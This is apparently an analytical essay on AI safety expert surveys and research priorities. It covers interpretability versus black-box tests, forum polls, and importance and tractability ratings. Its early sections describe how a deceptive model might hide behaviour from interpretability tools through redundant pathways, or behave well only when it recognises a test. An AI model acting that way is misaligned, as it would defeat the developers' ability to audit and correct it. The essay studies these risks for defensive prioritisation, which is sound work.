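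Supporters thought developers could use interpretability to audit a model before release, watch for dangerous changes while it is running, or find out what went wrong after a serious failure. Some considered it a gamble, because neural networks may not contain any structure that people can understand. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, put it in the "big if true" category.

#### Hubinger's argument for interpretability

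Evan Hubinger considered interpretability essential. He most wanted to test for deception, as when a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal. He argued that training is an automated search for a model that scores well, and that many different models, some of them possibly deceptive, could achieve the same score.

Which model the search finds depends partly on the training method's built-in tendencies. Developers can adjust the method, but an adjustment might make a deceptive model much less likely or much more likely, and they have very little ability to tell which. Tests wouldn't resolve this, since a deceptive model would try to behave well in them. Hubinger concluded that developers need to look inside the model to find out reliably whether it is deceiving them.

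#### Cotra's argument for black-box tests

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, and Ryan Greenblatt both wanted a larger share of the effort to go to black-box evaluations. Cotra thought researchers were already making a lot of progress on these evaluations, which could provide "up to 85% of what we need". She thought interpretability had made no progress and had no good definition. People hoped that breakthroughs would let interpretability provide 100%, but she doubted there was enough time.

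Cotra's 85% was a figure of speech in an interview, and in practice the field can pursue both approaches. If it could choose only one, and interpretability either worked perfectly or not at all, then taking the figure literally, the field should choose interpretability only if the chance of a timely breakthrough were above 85%.

The case for putting most of the effort into black-box tests is strong if the missing 15% consists of ordinary failures that developers can notice and repair after release. But Hubinger worries that it could include a model that passes every test and then takes over, in which case catching all the other failures won't help much. Even if he is right that only interpretability can rule out deception, researchers may not get it working in time.

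#### Other directions

Some interviewees wanted technical governance work. David Krueger favored research that shows policymakers how serious the problem is, including demonstrations of dangerous behavior. Ben Cottier wanted to know how an international watchdog could detect that someone was training a large model.

Two interviewees wanted safeguards, such as reliable off-switches, that would work even if a model had bad goals. Adam Gleave argued for making AI systems harder to trick. Many plans for scalable oversight have one AI supervise another, and if each can fool the other, people may find it very hard to notice that the supervision has failed.

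When asked how the AI safety community might have prevented a catastrophe, eight interviewees emphasized technical solutions. Five of them described thorough safety tests, and four described scalable oversight, which belongs to a category that came only third in AE Studio's ranking. Four interviewees thought anything that improves society's understanding of the problem is likely to help. Richard Ngo, one of the four, argued that scientists' plans constantly fail and many discoveries are accidents, so he preferred to advance knowledge without predicting exactly how it would be useful. Such research is hard to rank alongside agendas that each have their own theory of how they will make AI safe.

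### Could a deceptive AI fool both methods?

Interpretability can rule out deception only if it works on a model that is trying to hide something. In July 2026, CaML asked forum readers whether deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviors from mechanistic interpretability tools. As examples, it said a model could encode a behavior redundantly across several pathways, so a tool that finds one would miss the others, or use internal representations that the tools don't capture.

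CaML reported that 84% of the forum readers who voted agreed. The 14 panelists were much less sure, averaging +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5, with a standard deviation of 2.6. For a random sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval would be about −1.1 to +1.9, so we can't tell from the panel which way researchers lean.

The panelists' comments are more useful than their average. One expected a "cat-and-mouse" contest between models and tools. Another thought models would evade the tools only if developers applied strong training pressure or gave an AI great influence over training, such as the training of its successor. If developers train a model by penalizing it whenever a tool detects a deceptive thought, it may learn either to stop having such thoughts or to have them in a form the tool can't detect. Developers can avoid much of this problem by using the tool only for checking and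 never as a training signal.

CaML told forum readers to read predictions as covering roughly the next two years unless the statement specified otherwise, but they may also have been thinking about more distant AI systems. One reader who discussed the statement did not think existing AIs could meaningfully control their internal activity but guessed that future ones would. Someone can also agree that deceptive AIs will be able to evade the tools and still expect the tools to catch most of them. The 84% therefore shows widespread doubt that interpretability can give a guarantee, which is the role Hubinger had in mind for it, but it doesn't show that readers think the research is a waste of effort.

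Evaluations face a similar threat, because a model that recognizes a test can behave well only during the test. Another statement in the July polls was that this will make benchmarks useless, meaning that people should stop treating their results as evidence of how models behave elsewhere. In the comments on CaML's polls, Tim Hua suggested that developers could use real usage data to build tests so realistic that even a slightly superhuman AI would be unsure whether it was being tested. Another reader replied that being unsure might be enough. A model that assigns a 30% chance to being in a test may behave better than one that assigns no chance.

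Jasmine Brazilek of CaML answered that the problem may be small if models also often suspect a test during everyday use. Presumably they would then behave well there too. A fourth reader worried that benchmarks could create a false sense of security, but thought they might still be useful alongside good enough interpretability. That would be a reason to fund both of the field's favorite agendas, since each could catch some of the deception that the other misses.

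### What summit attendees wanted more of in 2026

Technical research ranked low in the survey of people attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security. The organizers asked which sub-fields most needed significantly more resources and let each person choose up to three of 14. Only 15% of the 58 respondents chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth. If everyone had made three choices and the choices had been spread evenly, 21% of respondents would have chosen each sub-field. The most popular choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States.

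The summit's other question about resources was about priorities "on the current margin", answered on a scale from −2 to +2. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, and takeover by people using AI averaged +0.78. "Better futures" work, which aims to make the future go well, not just to avoid catastrophe, averaged +0.51.

Attendees could give these answers and still find alignment research promising, because a question about the margin concerns what the next dollar or researcher would achieve, given everything the field already does. Suppose that $100 million of alignment research has cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, and another $10 million would cut it by 0.2 points. Suppose also that hardly anyone works on AI-enabled coups, and the first $10 million spent there would cut the risk by 0.5 points. Someone who believed this could call alignment research the most valuable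 work in the field and still want the next $10 million to go to preventing coups.

Some attendees clearly reasoned this way. One called all the listed issues extremely important and said their answers focused on which ones seemed most neglected. Another wanted the community to spend less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism, because national security agencies were likely to deal with it in the near term.

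The word "resources" was also vague. Attendees who wrote memos for the summit broadly agreed that AI safety was short of talent, not funding. Respondents who took "resources" to mean money could have left technical research off their lists because they thought it needed skilled people more than grants. One respondent wrote that the answer depended heavily on who was giving the money and how they distributed it.

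AE Studio's ranking and the summit results don't show that opinion shifted from technical work to policy between 2024 and 2026. AE Studio took its categories from a review that deliberately left out governance and advocacy, so its respondents could not rank them above interpretability. The summit's participants were leaders from across existential risk work, and many were not alignment researchers. Interest in policy was also not new. When McLean asked how AI safety might have prevented a catastrophe, seven of the 17 interviewees emphasized regulation, almost as many as emphasized technical solutions.

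The organizers also did not ask attendees to compare technical agendas, since technical safety research was a single option. The memos do show that attendees disagreed about automated alignment research, which belongs to the third category in AE Studio's ranking. Some treated it as a viable strategy, while others doubted that it was any different from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best.

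### Should other disciplines play a larger role?

More than half of AE Studio's respondents wanted alignment to become more multidisciplinary, but they offered few practical proposals. AE Studio told Kidd that several people had mentioned epistemology, the study of knowledge. One respondent complained that the field was full of computer scientists "who don't know much about human nature" and thought it needed more behavioral science and game theory. Women were more likely than men to want a more multidisciplinary field, and slightly less likely to think that alignment researchers need a technical background. The sample included few women, which may have slightly lowered overall support for a more multidisciplinary field.

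In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics, 32 of them mainly in technical research. They asked about research that collects data directly from people, such as interviews and behavioral experiments. Researchers in every discipline valued these methods more than they used them. The technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than any other group.

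Bo and colleagues also had participants rate how useful different methods would be for studying four risks, including human extinction. Some of the methods involved human subjects, and others, such as automated benchmarks, did not. For serious risks that already exist, sociotechnical researchers, who study how AI and society affect each other, rated human methods 0.74 points higher than the alternatives. The preference was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers and 0.33 points smaller for risks that lie in the future. For a serious future risk such as extinction, that leaves technical researchers with a preference of only about 0.1 points:

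0.74 − 0.32 − 0.33 = 0.09

It makes sense that the advantage shrinks for future risks, because nobody can run an experiment on how people respond to a superintelligent AI. Researchers can study related questions now, such as how well people supervise an AI that knows more than they do. The survey may overstate interest in human research across the field, since people who care about the subject were probably more willing to respond.

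Participants reported that practical obstacles held them back more than doubts about the methods. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, while concerns about the usefulness or robustness of human research averaged 1.2. One interviewee had fully planned a study of how people interact with AI, estimated to cost $300,000, but could not run it after losing a major grant. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000.

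## What changes when importance and tractability are rated separately?

Several of the research areas that experts consider most important rank much lower once the experts also judge how much progress funding could produce. O'Brien and colleagues asked 53 specialists to rate both. Of the ten areas with the highest importance ratings, only five were among the ten with the highest combined scores. Controlling access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, tied for third on importance but ranked 44th on the combined score. AE Studio's respondents gave each agenda a single rating for how promising it was, so readers can't tell whether a low rating meant "unimportant" or "too hard".

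### What the respondents rated

The list had 105 research areas in 20 categories, such as interpretability, robustness and cybersecurity for AI models. O'Brien and colleagues built it from published overviews of the field and revised it after consulting about 15 experts. They included only technical work on a model or its immediate surroundings, including the hardware it runs on, and left out governance.

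Respondents chose one or more categories that matched their expertise and saw a short description of each area in those categories. For each area, they rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5. They could also answer "I don't know" or skip the area.

- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact).
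- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra funding for the area, spent within two years, would bring "significant, measurable advancements".

O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the two averages to get what they called a promise score:

promise = mean importance × mean tractability

Scores can run from 1 to 25, and an area that everyone rated 4 on both statements would score 16.

The respondents assessed about ten areas each. They made up 10.3% of the 515 people invited, although the write-up gives the response rate as 10.6%. Only 76 areas received at least three ratings on both statements. O'Brien and colleagues did not score the other 29, which include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and the safety of systems other than language models. They also include tests of whether AI can automate AI research, and methods for preventing AI from concentrating power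 in a few hands. At the 2026 summit, most respondents wanted more resources for the related danger of people using AI to seize power. The 2025 survey can't show whether specialists agreed, because the missing score doesn't mean they rated the area low.

### The areas with the highest scores

The table gives the top ten, with the number of raters in parentheses.

| Place | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
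| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Forecasting which capabilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, persuasion and situational awareness | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring and oversight of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
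| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 7 | Metrics and tests for multi-agent systems | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security of multi-agent systems | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| 9 | Quantifying cyber threats from advanced AI | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |

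Most of these areas would help people notice a dangerous capability or behavior early. The three lowest-scoring areas were theoretical work on why deep learning succeeds. AE Studio's respondents had also preferred evaluations to theory, but they judged interpretability as a single field. O'Brien and colleagues split it into seven areas that ranked far apart, from validating interpretability methods at 13th to feature and circuit analysis, the core of mechanistic interpretability, at 60th.

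O'Brien and colleagues also listed the 15 most promising areas and wrote that each averaged at least 4 on both statements. But two areas, safety in multi-agent interactions (3.86) and the mechanistic understanding of how language models reason (3.50), averaged below 4 on tractability. Following the stated rule would replace them with research on transparency and communication between agents, and with pluralistic value alignment, which tries to accommodate people with different values.

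Some of the write-up's conclusions are less well supported than its ranking. It advises funders to pay for scalable oversight tools, but the highest-ranked of the five scalable oversight areas, debate (in which AI systems argue and a person judges), came only 32nd. The advice may refer to monitoring agents, which came fourth.

The write-up also reports that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both statements, and presents this as a sign of broad optimism. But each respondent rated about ten areas. If someone had only a 30% chance of rating any given area that highly, and their ratings were independent, they would still have a 97% chance of doing so for at least one of ten areas.

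### Important but hard

O'Brien and colleagues singled out nine areas that averaged at least 4 on importance but much less on tractability.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Place by promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 44 |
| Supply chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) | 41 |
| Mechanistic understanding and limits of language models' reasoning | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 12 |
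| Preventing models from copying themselves elsewhere | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 58 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 31 |
| Confidential computing | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 23 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 (4) | 3.00 (4) | 52 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 39 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) | 47 |

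Six of the nine areas are security problems. Confidential computing, for example, uses isolated hardware to keep a model's weights secret while the model runs. Eliciting latent knowledge means finding out what a model knows but doesn't report. In iterated distillation and amplification, people use AI assistance to train a more capable AI, then repeat the process with the new one. The write-up's summary counts only eight such areas and describes them all as work on security or understanding models. It probably leaves out iterated distillation and amplification, which fits neither description.

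Only two of these nine areas had an average rating below 3 (neutral), so the summary goes too far in calling all nine "not tractable" at the scale of $10 million over two years. The average for mechanistic understanding of reasoning was halfway between "neutral" and "agree".

O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programs lasting two to five years for the security problems. That makes sense if $10 million is too little to redesign hardware or secure a supply chain. But they asked only about that amount, so we can't tell from the ratings whether $100 million would help. A respondent might equally have given a low rating because nobody has a good idea of how to spend the money.

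### Where raters agreed and disagreed

O'Brien and colleagues measured disagreement by variance, which is zero if everyone gives the same rating and about 4 if half the raters answer 1 and the other half 5. For each area, they averaged the variances of the importance and tractability ratings.

Raters agreed most about detecting hidden capabilities (0.29), multi-agent security (0.34), validating interpretability methods (0.44), evaluation methodology (0.45) and agent oversight (0.47). All five are among the 15 highest-scoring areas. This is partly because raters have little room to differ when their average is close to the top of the scale.

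The largest disagreements were over verifiable and robust AI architectures (2.80), feature and circuit analysis (2.56), datacenter security (2.21), limits on models' ability to perform harmful tasks (2.00) and tamper-proof hardware (1.95).

In the two most disputed areas, the averages are misleading. The importance of verifiable architectures, which are designs that allow mathematical guarantees about how a system will behave, averaged 3.92 among 12 raters. The published mean and variance are possible only if at least seven of them answered 5, three or four answered 1 or 2, and nobody answered 3, the neutral answer. The importance of feature and circuit analysis averaged 3.43 among seven raters, and again none of them can have chosen the neutral answer. A funder who read either average as mild support would miss that some experts thought the work important and others thought it was not.

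### How fragile is first place?

Only three people rated the importance of forecasting emergent capabilities, and all of them answered 5. If one had answered 3 instead, the score would have been:

(5 + 5 + 3) ÷ 3 × 4.25 ≈ 18.4

The area would then have come sixth, below cyber evaluations at 19.13.

Agent oversight's fourth place is more secure because nine people rated it. The published figures imply that their importance ratings were seven 5s, a 4 and a neutral 3. If one of the 5s had been a 3, the area's score would have fallen from 19.70 to about 18.8, and it would have dropped to fifth.

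With so few raters, some areas will get extreme averages by chance. The two areas that averaged a perfect 5.00 for importance had three raters each, as did the three areas with the lowest averages. The five areas with 14 or more raters all averaged between 3.8 and 4.4, but they belong to a single category, so mostly the same people probably rated them.

The two perfect averages may also come from the same three people, since both areas belong to the category on how language models learn, reason and scale. Four of that category's seven areas received too few ratings to score. The write-up describes its results as directional, and the table fits that description. The table is fairly good evidence that the respondents valued evaluation and monitoring, but very weak evidence that forecasting emergent capabilities should be funded before cyber evaluations.

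### What the definitions favor

Work on evaluations has an advantage on the tractability question because it usually produces a measurement, and a team can often build a new test within two years. A theorist may spend the same two years finding that an approach fails, which could be valuable but is hard to present as a "measurable advancement". O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions disadvantage long-term research. They chose a modest budget and a short period because they wanted to advise funders on what to do next rather than compare grand challenges.

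The importance question sets a low threshold for harm and doesn't measure how far a harm exceeds it. A respondent could strongly agree that one area would help prevent a $10 billion cyberattack and that another would help prevent human extinction, and both would get a 5. The stated reason for the low threshold is to capture serious harms while keeping the question accessible to experts from different backgrounds.

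A graded scale would preserve more of the difference. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the MIT and Queensland study of 272 experts, gave respondents five levels of harm. One level covered 1 to 99 casualties, and the next went up to a million deaths. The highest covered anything beyond that, so even this scale puts an accident that kills two million people at the same level as extinction.

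The importance statement also assumes that somebody implements the solution. A respondent who expects AI companies to ignore a security measure because it slows them down could still rate its importance 5. Some respondents to Bensinger's 2021 survey thought this was a likely way for alignment to fail, but the promise score doesn't account for it.

### Is it sound to multiply the averages?

Multiplying importance by tractability makes sense if benefits grow in proportion to progress. The value of funding an area is then the benefit of solving it times the share of the problem that the money would solve. An area that rates well on only one of the two may be a poor investment.

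But the respondents rated how strongly they agreed that each quantity was significant, rather than estimating its size. Suppose solving problem A would cut the risk of severe harm by 20%, and $10 million would get researchers a tenth of the way there. Solving problem B would cut the risk by 10%, but the same money would get them halfway. Funding A would then reduce the risk by 2% and funding B by 5%. A respondent who considers all four figures significant could give both problems the maximum score of 25.

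The ratings are also ordinal, so the step from "neutral" to "agree" may be larger or smaller than the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", but an average treats the steps as equal. Multiplying ratings adds another problem, because the result depends on where the scale starts. Relabeling the answers 0 to 4 would leave the top ten areas in the same order, but the highest score would go from about 4.6 times the lowest to almost ten times. A statement such as "twice as promising" would therefore be meaningless.

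Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, used a less forgiving formula to compare 68 possible security projects. Fourteen experts at a workshop rated importance from 1 to 5, and seven others rated the effort that each project would take. Researchers then counted the existing efforts directed at the same goal. The team converted the importance ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions in the experts' scoring guide, and calculated:

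cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Confidential computing ranked fourth on importance, but its cost-effectiveness score was 0.02, the lowest of the 20 projects with published scores. An online hub for security guides and training materials scored 2.29, over 100 times as much, although its importance was only about a fifth as high. In the 2025 survey, however, confidential computing ranked 23rd out of 76 areas. Average tractability ratings in that survey ranged only from 2.33 to 4.33, so the lowest rating reduced an area's score by less than half compared with the highest.

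Many of the most important AI security projects are also among the hardest, according to Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), which summarizes work the security company led with the research organization RAND. By the published scores, developing ways to audit the security of AI companies and their systems was the only project in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness.

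On the stretched importance scale, a few high ratings can largely determine the average. If seven people in a group of ten answer 4 and three answer 5, the average is 37, and the three contribute 300 of the 370 points. Gekker and colleagues warn that their scale may amplify extreme ratings. The scale is defensible if raters meant that a 5 was ten times as important as a 4. O'Brien and colleagues did not tell their respondents to use the ratings that way, so applying the same conversion to the 2025 ratings would be guesswork.

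The number of existing efforts also strongly affects the score. A project with one existing effort, however small, scores half as much as an otherwise identical project with none. O'Brien and colleagues used a simpler method. They asked what *additional* money would achieve, which lets respondents account for work already in progress, though they may not know about all of it.

### Letting experts rate only their own field

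O'Brien and colleagues encouraged people to rate only the areas they knew, because someone who studies datacenter security can judge its prospects better than someone who studies fairness. But as a result, different people rated different areas. All six multi-agent areas ranked in the top 18, with five to seven people rating the importance of each. Multi-agent work may be more promising than most, or the people who rated it may be more enthusiastic about their field than other specialists are about theirs.

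Respondents did not always favor their own field. The three people who rated deep learning theory had chosen it as matching their expertise, yet their average importance ratings for its four areas ranged from 2.00 to 2.67. So any bias toward one's own field probably differs between fields, and no single correction would remove it. Subtracting each respondent's average rating would remove differences in how generously people rate, but also any real difference between fields.

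Comparisons within a category are more reliable because roughly the same people rated everything in it. About ten people gave debate an average importance of 4.10, while reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which AI systems supply the ratings used in training, averaged 3.10. The difference between these two scores is better evidence than the difference between debate and multi-agent security, which were rated by different groups.

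Saeri and colleagues found that the choice of raters can matter a lot. Their experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, but everyone then chose three top concerns from the full list of 24. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth as a top concern but 20th for severity. The team suggested that risks outside people's expertise may seem more salient, or that experts care about things the severity scale doesn't capture. O'Brien and colleagues didn't ask all their participants a similar question, so they could not make this comparison.

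### Drafting a consensus instead of polling

Experts can also set priorities by agreeing on a text. O'Brien and colleagues noted that earlier overviews of the field, including the 2025 Singapore Consensus on research priorities, did not rank research directions. The 2026 edition of the Consensus lists urgent research under seven policy areas, such as cyber misuse, child safety and loss of control, but it also has no scores, votes or order of priority.

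The organizers circulated a draft to participants in a May 2026 conference in Singapore. They revised it over several rounds of written and in-person comments, looking for points of broad agreement. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff from AI companies, government safety institutes and universities.

Drafting solves some of the survey's problems. Contributors can ask for a research area they think the text has missed, whereas the 16 directions that respondents found missing from the 2025 survey were never rated. An area also doesn't need three willing raters to be included. The survey's entire ethics category went without scores, but the 2026 text prominently includes preventing AI-generated sexual abuse material and harm to vulnerable users. Contributors can also explain that one problem has to come before another, which a pair of ratings can't show.

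But a consensus text hides disagreement. A reader can't tell whether 95 contributors strongly supported a priority or 60 supported it and the rest decided not to object. Contributors also have little reason to leave out a colleague's priority, since they lose nothing by including it. A funder with $10 million would learn that evaluations, agent monitoring and tamper-resistant models all matter, but not which to fund first. The 2025 survey was at least an attempt to answer that question, and its published variances show where the experts disagree.

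Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds of a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. This lets experts correct misunderstandings without pressing them to approve a common text. It doesn't force agreement either. Only 27% of the experts chose the most common top concern, AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. Nobody has yet used this method on O'Brien and colleagues' list of research areas. Doing so might show whether the experts who rated verifiable architectures really disagree or had different kinds of system in mind.

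## Do answers differ by organization, seniority and specialism?

In Bensinger's 2021 survey, MIRI's staff rated the risk from misaligned AI far higher than people at other organizations did. This is the clearest difference between groups in any of the surveys, although it depends on only five people. Technical researchers also seemed more worried than strategy researchers, but that gap could easily be due to chance. Hardly anyone has tested whether the views of senior and junior researchers differ.

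### MIRI and everyone else

Bensinger replied to readers with average answers by employer to the misalignment question, which was about AI systems not doing what their deployers intend.

| Employer named | People | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| Any other | 22 | 28% | 26% |
| None | 16 | 45% | 35% |

The last row leaves out one person who gave a range. The middle row includes OpenAI's staff, whose answers had a mean of 21% and a median of 26%.

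These averages roughly determine the five MIRI respondents' answers. If their mean was exactly 80%, their answers add up to 400 points. The median was 70%, so the three lowest answers add up to at most 210 points and the other two to at least 190. Nobody in the survey answered above 98%, so three of the five answers were between 64% and 70%, and the other two were between 92% and 98%. Even their lowest answer was more than twice the median for people with other employers.

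A gap this wide is unlikely to be luck, even with five people. At least 11 of the 22 people with other employers answered 26% or less. If someone had shuffled the employers' names among the 27 answers at random, the chance of all five MIRI labels missing those 11 people would be:

(16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12) ÷ (27 × 26 × 25 × 24 × 23) ≈ 5%

The chance of a gap as wide as the observed one is even lower, because every MIRI answer was at least 64%, well above 26%.

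But five answers are too few to establish what MIRI's staff as a whole believed. The survey went to 17 of them, and the other 12 either didn't answer or didn't name their employer. The 16 people who named no employer gave fairly high estimates, with a mean of 45%, and some of them may have worked at MIRI. If the MIRI staff among them averaged 80% and the others averaged 28%, about five of the 16 were from MIRI. In that case, about ten of MIRI's 17 recipients answered, or 59%, against 38% for the survey as a whole. The high estimates may also have come from worried people at other organizations who preferred not to say where they worked.

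Excluding the five MIRI respondents lowers the survey's mean from 40% to about 35%. In the 2020 scenario survey, only one of the 43 people who named an affiliation worked at MIRI, so that survey's averages hardly reflect MIRI's views.

Bensinger ran the survey partly on the suspicion that organizations disagree so much that the results depend heavily on who is invited. Judging the chart of answers by eye, Bensinger saw a fair amount of disagreement between organizations even with MIRI set aside. The published figures are too sparse to test this. A footnote to *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* identifies six answers from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research center at Oxford. Five put the misalignment risk at roughly 10% to 15%, and the sixth put it at 40%. Bensinger listed these answers only because they coincided or nearly coincided with someone else's on the chart.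 The footnote would therefore omit FHI staff with more unusual views, so the cluster of low estimates may not represent FHI as a whole.

#### Do employers shape views?

MIRI's high estimates could have several causes. People who already think misaligned AI will probably ruin the future have more reason than most to apply to an organization known for that view. Once there, they will often hear the arguments for it from colleagues they respect. People who come to disagree may also leave sooner. Each of these would produce the same gap, and the survey asked people for their views only once, so it can't show whether working at MIRI makes people more pessimistic.

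Asking new employees the question when they arrive, and again two years later, would help to separate the explanations. If MIRI's recruits already answered 70% on their first day, choice of employer would account for most of the gap. Former employees' answers would also help. Bensinger invited people who had recently left OpenAI, but the chart doesn't show them separately.

A reader of the results suggested asking respondents for two numbers, one based on their own reasoning and one that also accounts for other people's opinions. The reader expected the second set of answers to be closer together. Comparing the two within an organization would show how much colleagues defer to each other. If five people all defer to the same influential colleague, their answers add little information to that colleague's.

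### Technical and strategy researchers

Respondents to the 2021 survey could tick one box if they had done a lot of technical safety research and another for governance or strategy research. Bensinger published a chart for each group, but the only published counts come from the test of a prediction he made in 2017 after talking with a researcher outside MIRI.

The prediction was that at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley would see more than a 10% chance of disaster. Bensinger tested it with the shortfall question, which asked about too little technical research.

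| Respondents at the five organizations | Answered above 10% | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical researchers | 10 of 15 | 67% |
| Strategy researchers only | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Both groups | 11 of 19 | 58% |

Bensinger accepted that the prediction had failed and attributed the failure partly to changes in the field since 2017. Bensinger also doubted the original claim and regretted repeating it in 2021 without more hedging.

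Among technical researchers, though, the prediction failed only narrowly. If the true share answering above 10% were 80%, a random sample of 15 people would still contain ten or fewer who did so about 16% of the time. With the strategy researchers included, the result was 11 out of 19, and the chance of a count that low is only about 2%. The prediction therefore failed clearly only if "AI safety researchers" includes strategy researchers, which is debatable.

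The result also depended on the exact threshold. At least two of the five technical researchers who didn't count toward the prediction had answered exactly 10%, one at FHI and one at CHAI. If Bensinger had predicted "at least 10%" instead of "more than 10%", at least 12 of the 15 (80%) would have counted.

Only four people did only strategy work, so the difference between 67% and 25% could be due to chance. If specialism made no difference, and 11 of the 19 answered above 10%, there would be an 18% chance that at most one of those 11 was among the four.

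Much of the apparent difference between specialisms may be a difference between MIRI and other organizations. Bensinger sent the survey to MIRI's research team, so the five MIRI respondents were probably all technical researchers, and given their answers to the misalignment question, they probably all answered above 10% here. If so, only five of the other ten technical researchers answered above 10%. Five out of ten against one out of four is very weak evidence of a difference.

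The shortfall question covers only losses that more technical research would have prevented, so even if strategy researchers really do give lower answers, that wouldn't show they are less worried about AI. Someone who thinks the main danger lies in how companies and governments use AI can give a low answer and still expect a disaster. One respondent answered 20% to this question and 50% to the misalignment question, and explained that work on deployment is very important but isn't technical research.

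### Hardly anyone has tested seniority

AE Studio's 2024 survey has the most information on seniority. About 18% of respondents (some 22 people) said they led or helped to lead an alignment organization. Berg and colleagues found "an interesting pocket of extremely optimistic" people among these leaders, based on a question about whether respondents see themselves as optimists or as having a "glass-half-full" mentality.

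This measured temperament rather than optimism about alignment. Someone who expects most projects to go well may still think alignment will probably fail. Berg and colleagues suggested that good leaders need to believe their efforts will pay off. Another possible explanation is that optimists are more willing to take the risk of starting an organization. These leaders are not necessarily senior, since many may run small groups.

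Respondents with a published alignment paper were about 20 percentage points less likely than the rest to support slowing down AI development, which is the best evidence of a difference in opinion. Support across the whole sample was about two thirds, which suggests that the two groups were of similar size. If so, chance alone would produce a gap this wide only about 2% of the time. However, a respondent noticed the gap while looking through AE Studio's online tool, and anyone who tries enough comparisons will find a few gaps this striking. Publication is also a crude measure of seniority, since a student may already have a paper and a researcher with five years at an AI company may have none.

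AE Studio checked its results using stricter criteria for who counted as a researcher. This check makes a very large effect of experience on answers unlikely, but the survey could easily have missed a moderate one. About 50 respondents had at least two years' experience and about 75 had less, so a difference of up to about 18 percentage points between the two groups could be due to chance.

AE Studio also surveyed about 250 people involved in effective altruism but not in technical alignment work. It found no cutoff in years of involvement above and below which people differed significantly in how promising they considered work on AI risk. This is some evidence against a strong effect of experience, but it comes from a different population.

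AE Studio's write-ups don't report whether experienced alignment researchers are more or less hopeful than newcomers that the field is on track, but anyone could check this with the data in the *Alignment survey dashboard*.

### Gender and personality

In AE Studio's survey, women were keener than men to involve other disciplines, and slightly less likely to see alignment as fundamentally about controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. Berg and colleagues concluded that women and men in the field have meaningfully different views on basic questions, and recommended recruiting more women.

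The evidence that women's views differ from men's is thin, though recruiting more women may be a good idea anyway. Only about a dozen women took part, so one woman changing her answer would move the women's percentage by about eight points. Data on MATS applicants offer some support, because women were more likely than men to be interested in cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can cooperate. MATS thought this fitted the preference for coexistence, but someone can want to research cooperation between AI systems without believing that alignment is about coexistence.

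Respondents also filled in standard personality questionnaires and scored higher than the general population on neuroticism (sensitivity to negative emotions), openness, conscientiousness and extraversion. The difference was biggest for neuroticism. Berg and colleagues suggested that this sensitivity may help draw people to AI safety. Spending all day on possible catastrophes could also make people more anxious. Age may contribute too, because the sample was young and younger adults tend to score higher on neuroticism.

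Liberty was the best predictor of views on slowing AI development in a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees built from random portions of the data. The model also predicted many of the respondents' other views on alignment better than chance. Self-control was the most useful trait for predicting how promising respondents found research on controlling AI.

These pairings may mean little, because a model of this kind always ranks one trait highest, even if that trait helps only slightly. The ranking also doesn't show the direction of the effect. People who value liberty highly might oppose a slowdown because they dislike government restrictions, or support it because they fear that powerful AI would threaten freedom. Berg and colleagues called the exercise interesting but "not particularly actionable".

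Political differences are even harder to study in this sample because only four respondents called themselves conservative, while about 55% called themselves progressive to some extent.

### People who expect AGI sooner

At the 2026 summit, attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward more resources for the danger of misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially toward fewer. The overall average of −0.14 doesn't show this difference. If, hypothetically, 27 of the 59 respondents expected AGI by 2032 and averaged +0.3, while the other 32 averaged −0.5, the overall average would be about −0.13.

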